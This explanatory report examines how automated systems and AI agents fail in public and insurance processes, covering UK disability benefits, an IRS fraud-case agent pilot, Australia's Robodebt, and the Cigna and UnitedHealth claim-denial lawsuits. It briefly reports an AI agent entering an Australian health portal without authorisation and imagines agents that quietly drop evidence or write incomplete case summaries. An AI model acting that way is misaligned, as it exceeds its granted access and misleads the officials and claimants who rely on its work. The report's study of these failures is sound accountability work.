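# AI agents in institutional and bureaucratic processes: how they fail, who answers for them, and how they can be checked

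## What institutions assume about those who act in them

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that pursues a goal over several steps and can use tools such as a web browser, an email account or a payment card. According to *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations* (Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner, 2025), major developers first offered ordinary users agents that could operate a computer in autumn 2024. People now use AI to write applications, complaints and lawsuits, and public bodies have begun testing agents on the resulting case files. The procedures that both sides follow are older and were designed for people.

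### One claim, from form to tribunal

The Personal Independence Payment (PIP) is a British benefit for people with a long-term illness or disability, and the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) decides who gets it. According to *How do I claim PIP?*, a guide by the charity Turn2us, claimants gather copies of medical records and letters from people who know about their condition, and write their name and National Insurance number on every document. They then describe on a form how the condition affects their daily life and return the form by a deadline. The DWP may call them to an assessment in person, by phone or by video before sending its decision. Claimants who disagree have one month to ask the DWP to look at the decision again, a step called "mandatory reconsideration". If that fails, they have one more month to appeal to an independent tribunal, according to Mencap's *How to claim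 Personal Independence Payments (PIP)*.

Most institutional processes follow roughly the same steps. Someone submits a request in a prescribed form with evidence, an official with the authority to decide weighs the evidence against rules, the institution gives notice of the result, and the person affected can challenge it before someone else. Tax audits, building permits and insurance claims use different names for these steps.

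### Agents, decision systems and chatbots

Institutions have used software in bureaucratic processes for decades, and much of it is called AI. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) sorts these systems into five classes. It separates two systems only when the technical difference between them affects a public value such as accountability or procedural justice, so a gain in accuracy alone is not enough. For example, two systems belong in different classes if a citizen can contest the output of one but not the other.

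Programmers write the rules of a hand-coded system, as they did for the platforms that determine eligibility for benefits in Florida, Texas and California. A glass-box system learns its rules from data, but experts can still read them. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, for example, scores families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect with a logistic regression, whose coefficients an auditor can inspect. A black-box system learns logic that even experts find hard to inspect. Amazon abandoned one that screened job applications after it had learned to mark down references to women's colleges. An outside company gives a general-purpose system, such as a large language model, broad training, and the institution adapts it to its own task. New York City's MyCity chatbot, a system of this type, wrongly told business owners that they could take a cut of their workers' tips. An agentic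 system acts on its surroundings over time in pursuit of a goal. The typology has only an early example of this type, Estonia's Bürokratt, a chatbot that its developers are rebuilding so that it can query state databases and eventually coordinate the agents of different agencies.

An automated decision system is software that applies fixed rules or a statistical score to a case. It may decide without a person, but it does not plan its own steps. A chatbot answers a question and leaves the next step to the person who asked. Cohn (2026), in *IRS chatbot results may be wrong*, reported that wrong answers from the chatbots of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, could lead taxpayers to file incorrect returns. The taxpayer still files the return in that case, whereas an agent could file it for them. The distinction between chatbots and agents is not sharp in practice, since many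 chatbots can now search the web, and Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, count consumer chatbots as agents for that reason.

The distinction changes what an overseer has to look at. With an eligibility calculator, an auditor can compare one output with the rule and the evidence and say whether it was right. But suppose a benefits office gives an agent a PIP file and tells it to get the claim ready for decision. The agent discards a doctor's letter that it classifies as a duplicate, writes to the claimant for a document she has already sent, sets a deadline, and marks the claim incomplete when the deadline passes. Each step might look reasonable on its own, and none is a decision on the claim, but the claimant still loses. For Rystrøm and colleagues, oversight therefore moves from the single decision to "process-level action". The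 overseer has to ask whether the limits on the agent are suitable, and needs to be able to watch it and step in while it runs.

A fast agent may act before anyone has time to intervene. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) concludes that a manager who approves an agent is therefore approving a policy for a whole class of actions, and that the less time there is to intervene, the more the organisation must decide in advance about what the agent may do and how to undo its actions. Both conclusions follow from a theoretical model, and nobody has yet tested them across organisations.

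Public bodies seem poorly set up to oversee AI agents continuously. Schmitz and colleagues interviewed six German officials at three federal agencies, two state agencies and one municipal agency. The units for data protection, cybersecurity and accessibility were generally separate from the projects they checked. They could veto a project, and they reviewed it when something changed, such as the kind of data it used or its stage of deployment. Once they had approved it, oversight mostly stopped. Some officials admitted to trimming their projects before these units saw them. Occasional approval is a poor match for an agent that acts continuously, though six people, all of whom had taken a course that one of the researchers coordinated, cannot show how common this arrangement is, even in Germany.

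### What the procedure takes for granted

Asking an institution for something takes effort. *Administrative Burden* (Moynihan, Herd and Harvey, 2014) divides the burden on citizens into learning, psychological and compliance costs. Learning costs come from finding out that a service exists and whether one qualifies. In surveys, 43% of the people eligible for the Earned Income Tax Credit, a US tax credit for low earners, did not know of it. Psychological costs include stigma, stress and the loss of autonomy. In a survey of people who probably qualified for food stamps but did not receive them, 27% said they would not apply, and many did not want other shoppers to see them paying with food stamps. Compliance costs come from forms, documents and deadlines. According to Citizens Advice's *Challenging a PIP decision*, a PIP claimant who uses the official form to ask for a reconsideration has to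 fill it in, print it and post it, because the DWP does not accept it online.

Moynihan and colleagues accept that many such burdens serve a legitimate purpose, such as telling eligible people from ineligible ones, though politicians also raise or lower them to change a policy quietly. Whatever the intention, burdens reduce the number of requests, which makes them a form of friction. Schmitz and colleagues use a simple model in which people submit a request when the benefit they expect exceeds the burden of submitting it. The model describes whole populations fairly well, though it describes individuals badly. If the burden falls, more people apply, as happened in Boston, where reports to the city rose by 33% after it introduced an app for them. An agent can lower all three kinds of burden at once by explaining the rules, filling in the form and making the follow-up calls. Many services already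 run close to capacity, so a surge of AI-written requests can strain them (agentic flooding).

Friction is a crude way to screen applicants, so it would be a mistake to regret the lost effort too much. Nearly everyone who qualifies for Social Security or Medicare receives it, while estimates collected by Moynihan and colleagues put take-up of food stamps at two-thirds. The people who drop out are not reliably the ones with the weakest claims.

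Procedures also need an identifiable person behind each act. The name and number on every page of a PIP file identify someone the department can question, pay or prosecute, and the official handling the file acts under powers that somebody gave her. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), an Australian proposal for tying every agent to a responsible person, argues that the constitution rests on delegation to human actors. The paper raises, but does not settle, the question of whether a government may hand core functions to autonomous systems without meaningful oversight at scale, and it has its own remedy to promote. Identity was already insecure before agents arrived. An IRS official estimates that fraudsters try to get at taxpayer information about a billion times a month.

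Institutions also assume that those who act in them work at a human pace. New PIP claims took 18 weeks to decide in the quarter to April 2026, according to Benefits and Work's *PIP assessments continue to get tougher*. The median reconsideration took 79 days in January 2026, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Personal Independence Payment*. American victims of tax identity theft wait far longer. Biometric Update's *IRS weighs AI triage for identity theft backlog nearing 257,000 cases* describes an audit of 114 cases that the agency closed in fiscal 2023. They took 655 days on average, including 533 days before an employee was free to start. Three of the cases sat for more than two years and were then finished on the day an employee received them. These delays are hard to defend, but a human pace limits how many mistakes an office can make before the first complaint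 arrives, and a one-month deadline is reasonable only when both parties need weeks to act.

Officials can be slow, but they can make exceptions. A PIP claimant who cannot finish the form in time may ask for an extension, and someone at the department can grant it. Hand-coded software moved much of this discretion from officials to the people who code the rules. Rystrøm and colleagues describe a rule that refuses a benefit to anyone with more than six months of continuous unemployment, which may exclude women on maternity leave. A caseworker could notice this, but the program applies the rule to everyone. Agents bring back a kind of discretion, because the model chooses among several courses of action at every step, but perhaps no one decided that the agent should make these choices.

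The last safeguard is that people complain when an institution gets things wrong, but few pursue a complaint as far as a hearing. In DWP's *Personal Independence Payment official statistics to April 2026*, tribunal hearings overturned only 3% of initial decisions that followed an assessment, although claimants won 64% of PIP appeals in the quarter covered by Benefits and Work's *Almost 100,000 wait for appeal as success rates fall*. Of those who completed a reconsideration of an initial decision, 34% went on to lodge an appeal, and in 19% of the appeals the department changed its decision before the hearing. Neither the 3% nor the 64% is the true error rate. The 3% leaves out every mistake that nobody pursued, and the 64% would not carry over to people who gave up, because those with strong cases are presumably more likely to persist. Some claimants also have good reason to stop. Citizens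 Advice warns that a person who challenges the amount or length of an award may find the whole claim reopened and lose it.

### Who has to explain, and to whom

An appeal is one instance of accountability, a word that often means little more than good conduct. Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines it more narrowly as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The actor can be an official or an agency, and the forum can be a court, a parliament, an audit office, a superior or a journalist. Consequences range from a fine to a ruined reputation, and they are part of the definition because without them the actor merely supplies information. On this view, openness alone does not amount to accountability, since an agency can publish everything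 it does without any particular body examining it. In the PIP case, the DWP is the actor, the tribunal is the forum, and the consequence is that the tribunal can overturn the decision.

An AI agent is poorly suited to being the actor who is held to account. It can produce an explanation on request, but Rystrøm and colleagues caution that the text a language model generates may not reflect the real basis of its output. It is also hard to see what a tribunal could do to software that would count as a consequence. A person or organisation therefore has to be accountable instead. An accountability gap exists when harm has occurred and no one can be made to explain it, repair it or bear the consequences.

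Who should answer for an agent depends partly on whom it works for. The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts, and the agent's delegated authority is the set of acts the principal has permitted. The operator runs the agent and sets its permissions, and may be someone other than the principal. When a tax office uses an agent on its own files, the office is the principal and often the operator too, and courts and auditors already oversee it. When a claimant has an agent fill in her forms, the office sees her name and may never learn that software did the work. Other agents act for neither the institution nor anyone dealing with it. The OpenAI agent that entered an Australian health statistics portal in June 2026 belonged to an operator with no business there, so no application or contract connected it to the institution.

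AI agents that work for an institution usually come with the assurance that a person makes the decision. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it adequately, weakens that safeguard. Fluent language may make this bias worse, because an explanation can sound authoritative without accurately describing how the system reached its result.

### The US tax agency's pilot

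On 13 November 2026 Jim Clifford, who directs return integrity and compliance services at the IRS, told a conference that the agency was piloting an AI agent for potential fraud cases. According to FedScoop's *IRS eyes agentic AI tool to help staffers process potential fraud cases*, machine-learning models already flag unusual tax returns, and the agency compares these with other data to find those with a high risk of fraud or identity theft. The agent would then read and summarise what the taxpayer sends in reply, "build a case" and pass the case to an employee when a decision is needed. Clifford said that people would still make the judgements, and he gave no date for deployment.

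The IRS was in the early stages of adopting AI agents in January 2026. The Treasury's inventory of AI uses that month listed two agentic tools for the agency, one to check the code of its cloud infrastructure and one to route scanned mail. FedScoop's *IRS ramps up AI use amid staff cuts, Treasury inventory shows* reported that neither was yet in use.

An employee who receives an assembled case bases the decision on what is in it. Kerry Thornhill, in Contestability's *The IRS says an AI agent will “build a case”* (2026), imagines a taxpayer who has moved house and answers an identity check with a lease, a utility bill and a letter from her employer. The summary reads only "address documents provided". The employee, working through a queue, keeps the hold on her return, and the taxpayer cannot tell whether anyone saw the employer's letter. Nothing public shows that the pilot has involved a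 real taxpayer's file, but Clifford's account, as FedScoop reported it, leaves open whether employees will get the original pages or only the summary. Even a conscientious employee can catch an omission only if she has the original pages and the time to check them.

The IRS is short of time and documentation. The Treasury's inspector general examined five AI uses that help the agency select its workload and already affect people's cases. These are not agents and should be easier to document than agents, but two had no written impact assessment and four had no record of data quality testing, according to ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation*. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had warned in March 2026 that staff cuts put the IRS at risk of deploying AI without the resources to make sure it is used responsibly, as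 FedScoop's *IRS cuts may mean agency’s ‘AI efforts will not succeed,’ GAO says* reported.

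## Robodebt: an unlawful calculation applied to hundreds of thousands of people

From July 2015 to November 2019 the Australian government ran an automated scheme, known as Robodebt, to recover welfare payments it believed it had overpaid. Many of the debts did not exist, and the calculation behind them was unlawful. Robodebt is probably the best documented failure of automation inside a bureaucracy. A Royal Commission, Australia's highest form of public inquiry, heard 115 witnesses and obtained more than 958,000 documents from the government, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

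Robodebt's software was a hand-coded automated decision system that applied one formula to every case, not an AI agent. The scheme is relevant to AI agents because institutions are starting to use them in the same kind of process, which involves comparing records, sending a notice, setting a deadline and acting on the reply.

### From a tax record to a debt

Centrelink, Australia's welfare payments service, was part of the Department of Human Services (DHS), now called Services Australia. The agency was also involved when an OpenAI agent entered a Medicare portal in June 2026. Many Centrelink benefits depend on what a person earned in each fortnight, so recipients report their earnings every two weeks.

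*Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (Murphy, 2021), the Federal Court judgment that approved the first settlement, describes how the scheme worked. The program took a person's income from tax office records and divided it evenly over the fortnights of the period under review, a method known as income averaging. It then compared the result with what the person had reported. If the averaged figures implied an overpayment, the system automatically sent a letter asking the person to confirm or update their income by a set date. If the person sent nothing, or too little to explain the difference, the system treated the averaged income as the real income and sent a second letter that demanded repayment and mentioned the right to a review. If the person did not pay, the government could take the money from a tax refund or a bank account, go to court, and add a penalty.

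An invented case shows where the error comes from. Mia earns A$2,000 a fortnight in a casual job for the first 13 fortnights of the financial year. The work dries up, and she spends the other 13 fortnights on benefit, truthfully reporting that she earned nothing. Her employer never takes her off its books, so the tax record shows A$26,000 for the whole year. Averaging assigns A$1,000 to each of the 26 fortnights. Assume a simplified income test in which the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of fortnightly income above A$150 (the real tests were more complicated). The calculation then runs:

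- excess income per fortnight: A$1,000 − A$150 = A$850
- supposed overpayment per fortnight: A$850 × 0.5 = A$425
- supposed debt for the time on benefit: 13 × A$425 = A$5,525

Mia owes nothing. If the job had paid A$2,200 a fortnight, the false debt would have been A$6,175, even though her entitlement while out of work would have been the same.

Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight, but people on working-age benefits often don't. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, points out in *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* (The Conversation) that students fare particularly badly because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide. The Royal Commission concluded that averaging, as the scheme used it, was inaccurate and unlawful.

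### Proving that a debt does not exist

A government that claims a debt would normally have to show that the debt exists. Under Robodebt the discrepancy was enough, and the recipient had to disprove the debt. To do that, Mia would need payslips, bank statements or a letter from her former employer. The scheme reached back to the 2010–11 financial year, according to the Australian financial regulator's summary, *Robodebt Royal Commission* (APRA, 2024), so people sometimes had to find papers several years old. Murphy noted that many had great difficulty doing so.

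Sending a letter cost the department very little, but answering one could take a recipient days. Administrative burden usually leaves people who give up on an application without a benefit, but people who gave up on a Robodebt letter acquired a debt. Someone who didn't reply might have agreed with the letter, but it might equally have gone to an old address, or the employer might have closed. The Royal Commission wrote that "people were traumatised on the off-chance they might owe money", as quoted by Albanese in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

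The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. On average, it claimed roughly A$4,100 per person and recovered roughly A$2,000 from each person who paid. Some people lost far more. Felicity de Somerville, a mother in Melbourne, had A$11,500 taken from her bank account without warning in 2017, according to Michael West Media's *'Grossly disappointing'* (2026).

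Some of the 433,000 people did owe money. When the department recalculated some of the debts from payslips and bank statements, it found real overpayments, occasionally as large as the sum it had already recovered. The courts held the debts invalid because averaged income alone could not establish them. Nobody seems to have counted how many recipients were in Mia's position, and the sums of money do not measure much of the harm. Murphy read objections to the settlement from people who described shame, hardship and thoughts of suicide, and one mother told the court that her son had killed himself after receiving a demand. In the judgment on the second settlement, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), the court accepted that there were many documented deaths connected to the scheme.

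### The warnings

The government had legal advice before the scheme began. According to the Royal Commission's account, quoted by Beach, DHS put the idea in late 2014 to the Department of Social Services (DSS), which was responsible for welfare policy. DSS lawyers replied that the law required using the income a person had actually earned or received in each fortnight, and that averaging might not comply. Separate policy advice warned that the resulting debts might be wrong.

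A briefing to ministers in February 2015 included DSS's view that the law would have to change. Scott Morrison, then minister for social services and later prime minister, signed the briefing on 20 February. Less than two weeks later, the draft proposal for Cabinet stated that no legislation was needed. It did not mention averaging, and it falsely claimed that the way of assessing income would stay the same. Cabinet approved the scheme as the main part of a package that was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

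Part of the explanation for this reversal came out only in March 2026. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* reports that Mark Withnell intentionally misled DSS officers while DSS and DHS were preparing the proposal. Withnell was DHS's general manager of business integrity, according to Information Age's *Commission finds serious corrupt conduct in robodebt rollout*.

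The scheme drew heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. The Royal Commission considered its unfairness and probable illegality apparent at the beginning of 2017, and said the government should then have abandoned it or changed it drastically. Several things kept it going. Alan Tudge, the minister for human services, used information about welfare recipients in the media to discourage criticism, which the Royal Commission called an abuse of his power. The anti-corruption commission later found that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at DSS, intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, during his inquiry. In 2018 even the head of DHS raised concerns about the scheme's lawfulness with the department's chief lawyer, but it ran for another year or more.

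### Why losing at the tribunal changed nothing

Recipients who appealed often won. By 30 May 2017, the Administrative Appeals Tribunal (AAT), which could set debts aside, had rejected income averaging as the basis for a debt in about 29 decisions, according to Murphy. The department did not change its method or appeal to a court that could have settled whether averaging was a valid basis for a debt.

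Not appealing also helped the department by keeping these cases out of public view. The tribunal did not publish its decisions on a first review, but a further appeal within the tribunal would have been public. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* describes the Royal Commission's finding that DHS "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions" and that its silence shielded DSS from bad publicity. A recipient who won had only one debt cancelled, and Mia would have had no way of learning that the tribunal had already rejected the same calculation in someone else's case.

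The tribunal was a forum in Bovens's sense, but it could impose consequences only in the case before it. About 29 defeats put little pressure on the government when the system had already sent some 169,000 notices by January 2017. Appeals can correct a process that makes scattered mistakes, but they do much less against a single mistake that a computer repeats in every file, unless somebody is obliged to look at what the successful appeals have in common.

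A test case, *Amato v Commonwealth*, ended the practice. The government had already stopped raising debts based on averaging alone when, on 27 November 2019, it consented to court declarations that one woman's averaged debt was invalid. Murphy thought the government could have avoided much of the hardship by following the tribunal's decisions, or appealing them if it disagreed.

### Settlements and sanctions

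In July 2020 the government began refunding the money it had recovered and reduced the unpaid debts to zero. The class action filed in November 2019 therefore concerned mostly interest and further damages, and it ended in 2021 with a settlement of A$112 million. At that point Murphy saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials actually knew the scheme was unlawful, and he wrote that one should usually choose a stuff-up over a conspiracy as the explanation.

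The Royal Commission then published thousands of documents, many of which the recipients' lawyers had never seen. Two members of the class action sought to reopen the settlement, arguing that officials had knowingly or recklessly acted beyond their powers. The government agreed to pay up to A$548.5 million more, and Beach approved the new settlement in June 2026. Of that sum, A$475 million is for compensation, up to A$60 million is for administering it, and A$13.5 million is for legal costs. Around 116,000 people have registered.

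People whose money the government took can choose a fixed payment of A$1,750 without supplying evidence. People who never paid must show that the debt caused them a loss to receive A$1,000. One of them objected that the settlement required proof of harm from recipients in severe hardship, who had been least able to see a doctor or keep records. Beach considered the requirement proportionate. Claimants can instead ask for an individual assessment, with a cap of A$50,000 for psychiatric injury. The administrator expects to pay the last of those claims by the end of July 2028, thirteen years after the scheme began.

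Individual officials have faced lighter consequences. The public service's own investigation ended in September 2024 with fines and demotions but no dismissals. The National Anti-Corruption Commission examined six people and found serious corrupt conduct by two, Withnell and Wilson. It did not refer either of them to prosecutors because their key admissions to the commission cannot be used as evidence in a criminal trial and the remaining evidence was too weak.

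The Royal Commission found that Morrison had allowed Cabinet to be misled by failing to ask why DSS had apparently changed its position. The anti-corruption commission later cleared him of corrupt conduct, and Morrison (2026), in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, presents this as a rejection of the earlier findings. The two results are less contradictory than he suggests, since a minister can neglect an obvious question without being corrupt. Beach thought the case against the officials became stronger from 2017, but he did not have to decide it because he was approving a settlement. No court has tried the question of who knew what.

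### Which failures were the software's

The program worked as its designers had specified, so testing the code against its specification would have found no errors. The debts were invalid because the department relied on averaged income alone. Checking the calculations against a few hundred people's payslips would probably have exposed the problem within weeks.

Averaging also predated 2015, and an official with a calculator could have used it to raise an unlawful debt against Mia. Morrison calls averaging a longstanding practice. The Royal Commission also referred to the department's past use of it, but found that the new proposal went well beyond that use.

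The software made it possible to apply this calculation to hundreds of thousands of people. Under the older matching system, staff investigated only about 20,000 of some 300,000 discrepancies a year, choosing those with the highest risk. At that rate they would have needed more than 21 years to work through 433,000 people. According to press reports in December 2016, the automated system could send 20,000 notices a week. The program also removed the step where an official might have noticed that Mia's job was casual and telephoned her employer. This failure differs from automation bias, which requires a person to see the machine's recommendation.

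Calling the software a neutral tool would therefore be too generous. The promised savings presumably depended on raising debts without paying staff to gather evidence for each one. But people decided to treat silence as proof, left averaging out of the Cabinet proposal, declined to appeal the tribunal's decisions and deceived the Ombudsman, and better software would not have fixed any of that. An AI agent given the same job could have asked Mia's employer for her payslips or written her a more persuasive demand, depending on its instructions and how the department measured success.

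Two foreign scandals differ in how far faulty software was to blame. In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as having abused childcare benefits. From 2013 it used a self-learning risk model to choose applications for manual checks, and one of the model's inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Human review did not protect the parents, because officials often reclaimed a whole year's benefit over a minor fault such as a missing document. The highest administrative court accepted this strict reading of the law until 2019, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021. Michigan's unemployment insurance system, MiDAS, was closer to Robodebt. Between 2013 and 2015 it generated fraud accusations against claimants, often with no human review, and like Robodebt it could spread earnings evenly over a period, in this case the weeks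 of a quarter. Claimants had about ten days to answer a questionnaire, and a finding of fraud could bring a penalty of four times the sum in dispute. When the state reviewed 22,427 of the automated findings, it concluded that 93% of them did not involve fraud. An accurate program would have spared most of the people accused in Michigan, but in the Netherlands officials would still have made ruinous demands over small errors in the files that a better risk model selected.

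### Australian law since Robodebt

Australian law allowed computers to decide welfare cases before Robodebt began. Under the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999, a decision made by a computer program counts as a decision of the department's secretary. A recipient can therefore know whose decision it is without knowing how the program reached it.

The Royal Commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automation in government services, including publishing the rules and algorithms so that outside experts could examine them. It also wanted a body with the power to monitor and audit automated decisions. The Australian Government accepted all 56 recommendations, some only in principle, and the Attorney-General's Department began consulting on a framework in November 2024. In March 2026 an independent member of parliament was still calling for stronger regulation of automated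 decisions (Chaney, 2026, *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families*).

Parliament has made some narrower changes. In October 2024 it replaced the AAT with a new tribunal. The tribunal has a panel for cases that raise wider issues, and tribunal members must take account of the panel's guidance. That should make it harder for 29 similar decisions to go unnoticed. From 10 December 2026, an amendment to the Privacy Act will also require many organisations, including federal agencies, to state in their privacy policies what kinds of personal information they use in computer decisions that could significantly affect people. This would have told Mia little, since the first letter already mentioned her tax record. Publishing the formula would have helped her more, because she could have seen that the program had moved half her wages into months when she was out of work.

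## Automated handling of health insurance and disability claims

Under Robodebt, software sent demands for money without any official reviewing the file. American health insurers have less freedom to refuse care that way, because state law, Medicare's rules or their own contracts usually require a clinician to make the decision. Insurers therefore use software alongside a doctor or nurse, and most of the resulting disputes are about how much the clinician still decides.

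### From the doctor's request to the insurer's letter

An insurer can review a treatment before or after the patient has it. Under prior authorisation, the doctor asks first, sending a code for the proposed procedure, a code for the diagnosis and the medical records that support the request. With an ordinary claim, the doctor treats the patient and then asks for payment. Either way, the insurer checks whether the plan covers the service and whether the patient needs it ("medical necessity"), then sends a letter with its decision. A patient who disagrees can appeal, first to the insurer and then usually to an outside reviewer.

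Traditional Medicare, the federal insurance programme for people over 65 and some disabled people, has used prior authorisation for only a few services. According to the Federal Register's *Implementation of Prior Authorization for Select Services* (2025), a regional contractor compares a prior authorisation request with Medicare's coverage rules and returns either a "provisional affirmation" or a "non-affirmation".

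Software can do part of the work at every step. It can approve the clear cases and send the rest to staff, predict how long a patient will need care, flag a treatment that does not fit the diagnosis, or write the letter. Many of the rules let software approve a request but reserve denials for a clinician, presumably because a wrong denial may leave the patient without the treatment, whereas a wrong approval costs the insurer money.

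### Cigna's PxDx

Cigna, a large US health insurer, uses a process called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", on some claims. According to patients suing the company, the software picks out treatments that do not match preset criteria, and a Cigna doctor can then deny hundreds or thousands of claims in one batch without opening a patient's file.

The suit followed a 2023 article by the newsroom ProPublica, which cited company documents. ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors had denied over 300,000 requests in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total (recounted in InsuranceNewsNet, *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*). No court has tested the 1.2-second figure. Cigna called the article "misleading and inflammatory" and said that the lawsuits misunderstood how PxDx works and when the company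 uses it. In its answer to the patients' complaint, Cigna (2025) also denies that PxDx is an "algorithm".

Cigna's plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was necessary. The company argued that it had kept this promise because the patients themselves alleged that doctors were using PxDx to deny the claims. Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected that argument in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). He held that letting an algorithm make the decision while "a medical director pushes the button" contradicts the plain language of the plan. He reasoned the same way about a California statute that allows only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, to deny care as medically unnecessary. California had already tightened that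 statute by the time he ruled. Since January 2025, it has expressly barred software from denying care on this ground and required the clinician to consider the patient's own medical history.

Drozd was deciding whether to dismiss the case. A judge at that stage asks only whether the claims are plausible, according to Courthouse News, so the ruling did not establish that Cigna broke the law. Drozd also dismissed the patients' claim for the unpaid benefits because they had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to the treatment.

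Three of the six patients could not sue over PxDx, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, for whom the case is named. A Cigna medical officer stated that the company sends a separate letter whenever it denies a claim through PxDx and that it had sent none to these three, who had no evidence to the contrary. Their mistake is understandable, since patients cannot see how an insurer's doctor reviews their claims. Randall Rentsch received a letter that mentioned PxDx, but says he learned what Cigna was doing only from the ProPublica article.

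Rentsch and Samantha Dababneh are the remaining plaintiffs in California. By August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The parties proposed that the plaintiffs apply by 29 October for permission to sue on behalf of everyone affected. The trial date is 30 November 2027. A second class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

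### UnitedHealth's nH Predict

PxDx selects claims for denial, but nH Predict only makes a forecast, so its role in a denial is harder to determine. Many older patients move from hospital to a skilled nursing facility, and their insurer periodically reviews whether they still need to be there. naviHealth has done these reviews since July 2019 for UnitedHealth's Medicare Advantage plans, in which a private insurer provides Medicare benefits. UnitedHealth bought naviHealth in 2020.

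UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) gives the company's version of the process. nH Predict uses past experience with similar patients to estimate how long a patient will stay, how much therapy she will get and where she will go afterwards. A care coordinator, such as a nurse or physical therapist, uses the estimate to plan her discharge and to help choose the next review date. At that review, the coordinator collects the facility's records and either approves a longer stay or refers the case to a physician. Only physicians may deny care, and the company states that they apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict. naviHealth has about 2,000 coordinators and 122 of these physicians.

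The patients and families suing UnitedHealth allege that nH Predict in effect replaced the physicians. Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of their claims in February 2025 because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let the contract claims proceed because UnitedHealth had stated in its plan documents that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins left open whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions. No court has found that nH Predict denied anyone's care.

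Elkins also cited an October 2024 Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. This is the most damaging public evidence, but it does not show that the software caused the increase. UnitedHealth moved the reviews to a new company with its own staff at the same time, and any of these changes could have raised the rate.

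Even if UnitedHealth's account is accurate, the forecast can influence who loses coverage. Suppose nH Predict estimates a stay of 17 days and the coordinator schedules a review for day 16, when a physician must decide whether the patient still needs daily skilled care. Had the estimate been 30 days, the review might have happened two weeks later, when the answer could have been different. The timing can affect the decision even if the physician never sees the forecast and judges the case flawlessly. It therefore matters whether coordinators felt free to depart from the forecast, and Elkins ordered UnitedHealth to produce documents on how it evaluated, paid and disciplined them. She also ordered documents on whether it designed nH Predict to replace physicians, but let it withhold the tool's source code and the data behind it.

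In August 2026 UnitedHealth asked to add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, under which courts generally do not second-guess prices filed with a regulator (*Defendants' Motion to Amend*, 2026). The defence threatens the plaintiffs' case because they measure part of their loss by how much they overpaid for their insurance (*Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend*, 2026). Elkins allowed the amendment on 1 September and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their experts (*Minute Entry*, 2026).

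### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

The plaintiffs also allege that UnitedHealth knew its algorithm had "a 90% error rate", a figure that InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial* repeats. They base the figure on the share of appealed denials that were reversed. Because they also allege that only a tiny minority of patients appeal, the figure is nearly useless as an error rate.

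Suppose an insurer denies 1,000 requests. Ten patients appeal, and nine of them win. The reversal rate is 90%, but it describes ten denials, and nobody has looked again at the other 990. If the reviewers got all ten appeals right, and q is the share of the 990 that were wrong, then:

- wrong denials = 9 + 990 × q

If q is 5%, about 59 of the 1,000 denials (6%) were wrong. If q is 50%, 504 were wrong. Based on the appeals alone, the number could be anywhere from 9 to 999.

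Patients with strong cases are presumably more likely to appeal, as with the disability benefit claimants in Britain, so 90% would be too high for those who do not appeal. But very ill patients who badly need the treatment may also be the least able to write an appeal, so 90% could instead be too low. A reversal also does not always mean the first decision was careless. The patient may have sent a record the insurer had never seen, or the insurer may have paid to avoid a hearing.

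Estimating how many of the 990 denials were wrong would require clinicians to decide a random sample of perhaps 100 afresh. If 20 of the 100 were wrong, a fair estimate for the 990 would be 198. Adding the 9 wrong denials already known gives 207, or about 21% of all denials, give or take eight percentage points. Insurers hold the files and could do this at modest cost, but an outsider can't.

### WISeR: reviewers who share in the savings

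In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, expanded prior authorisation in traditional Medicare through the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model. The model covers Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, and CMS plans to run it until the end of 2031. Six technology companies use AI and similar tools to review requests for selected services, including electrical nerve stimulators, skin substitutes and steroid injections for pain, according to BHM's *Industry Watch Alert*. A provider can request approval in advance, or treat the patient first and have the claim reviewed before Medicare pays. According to Ensemble's *The WISeR Model*, a licensed clinician must review every non-affirmation before the company issues it.

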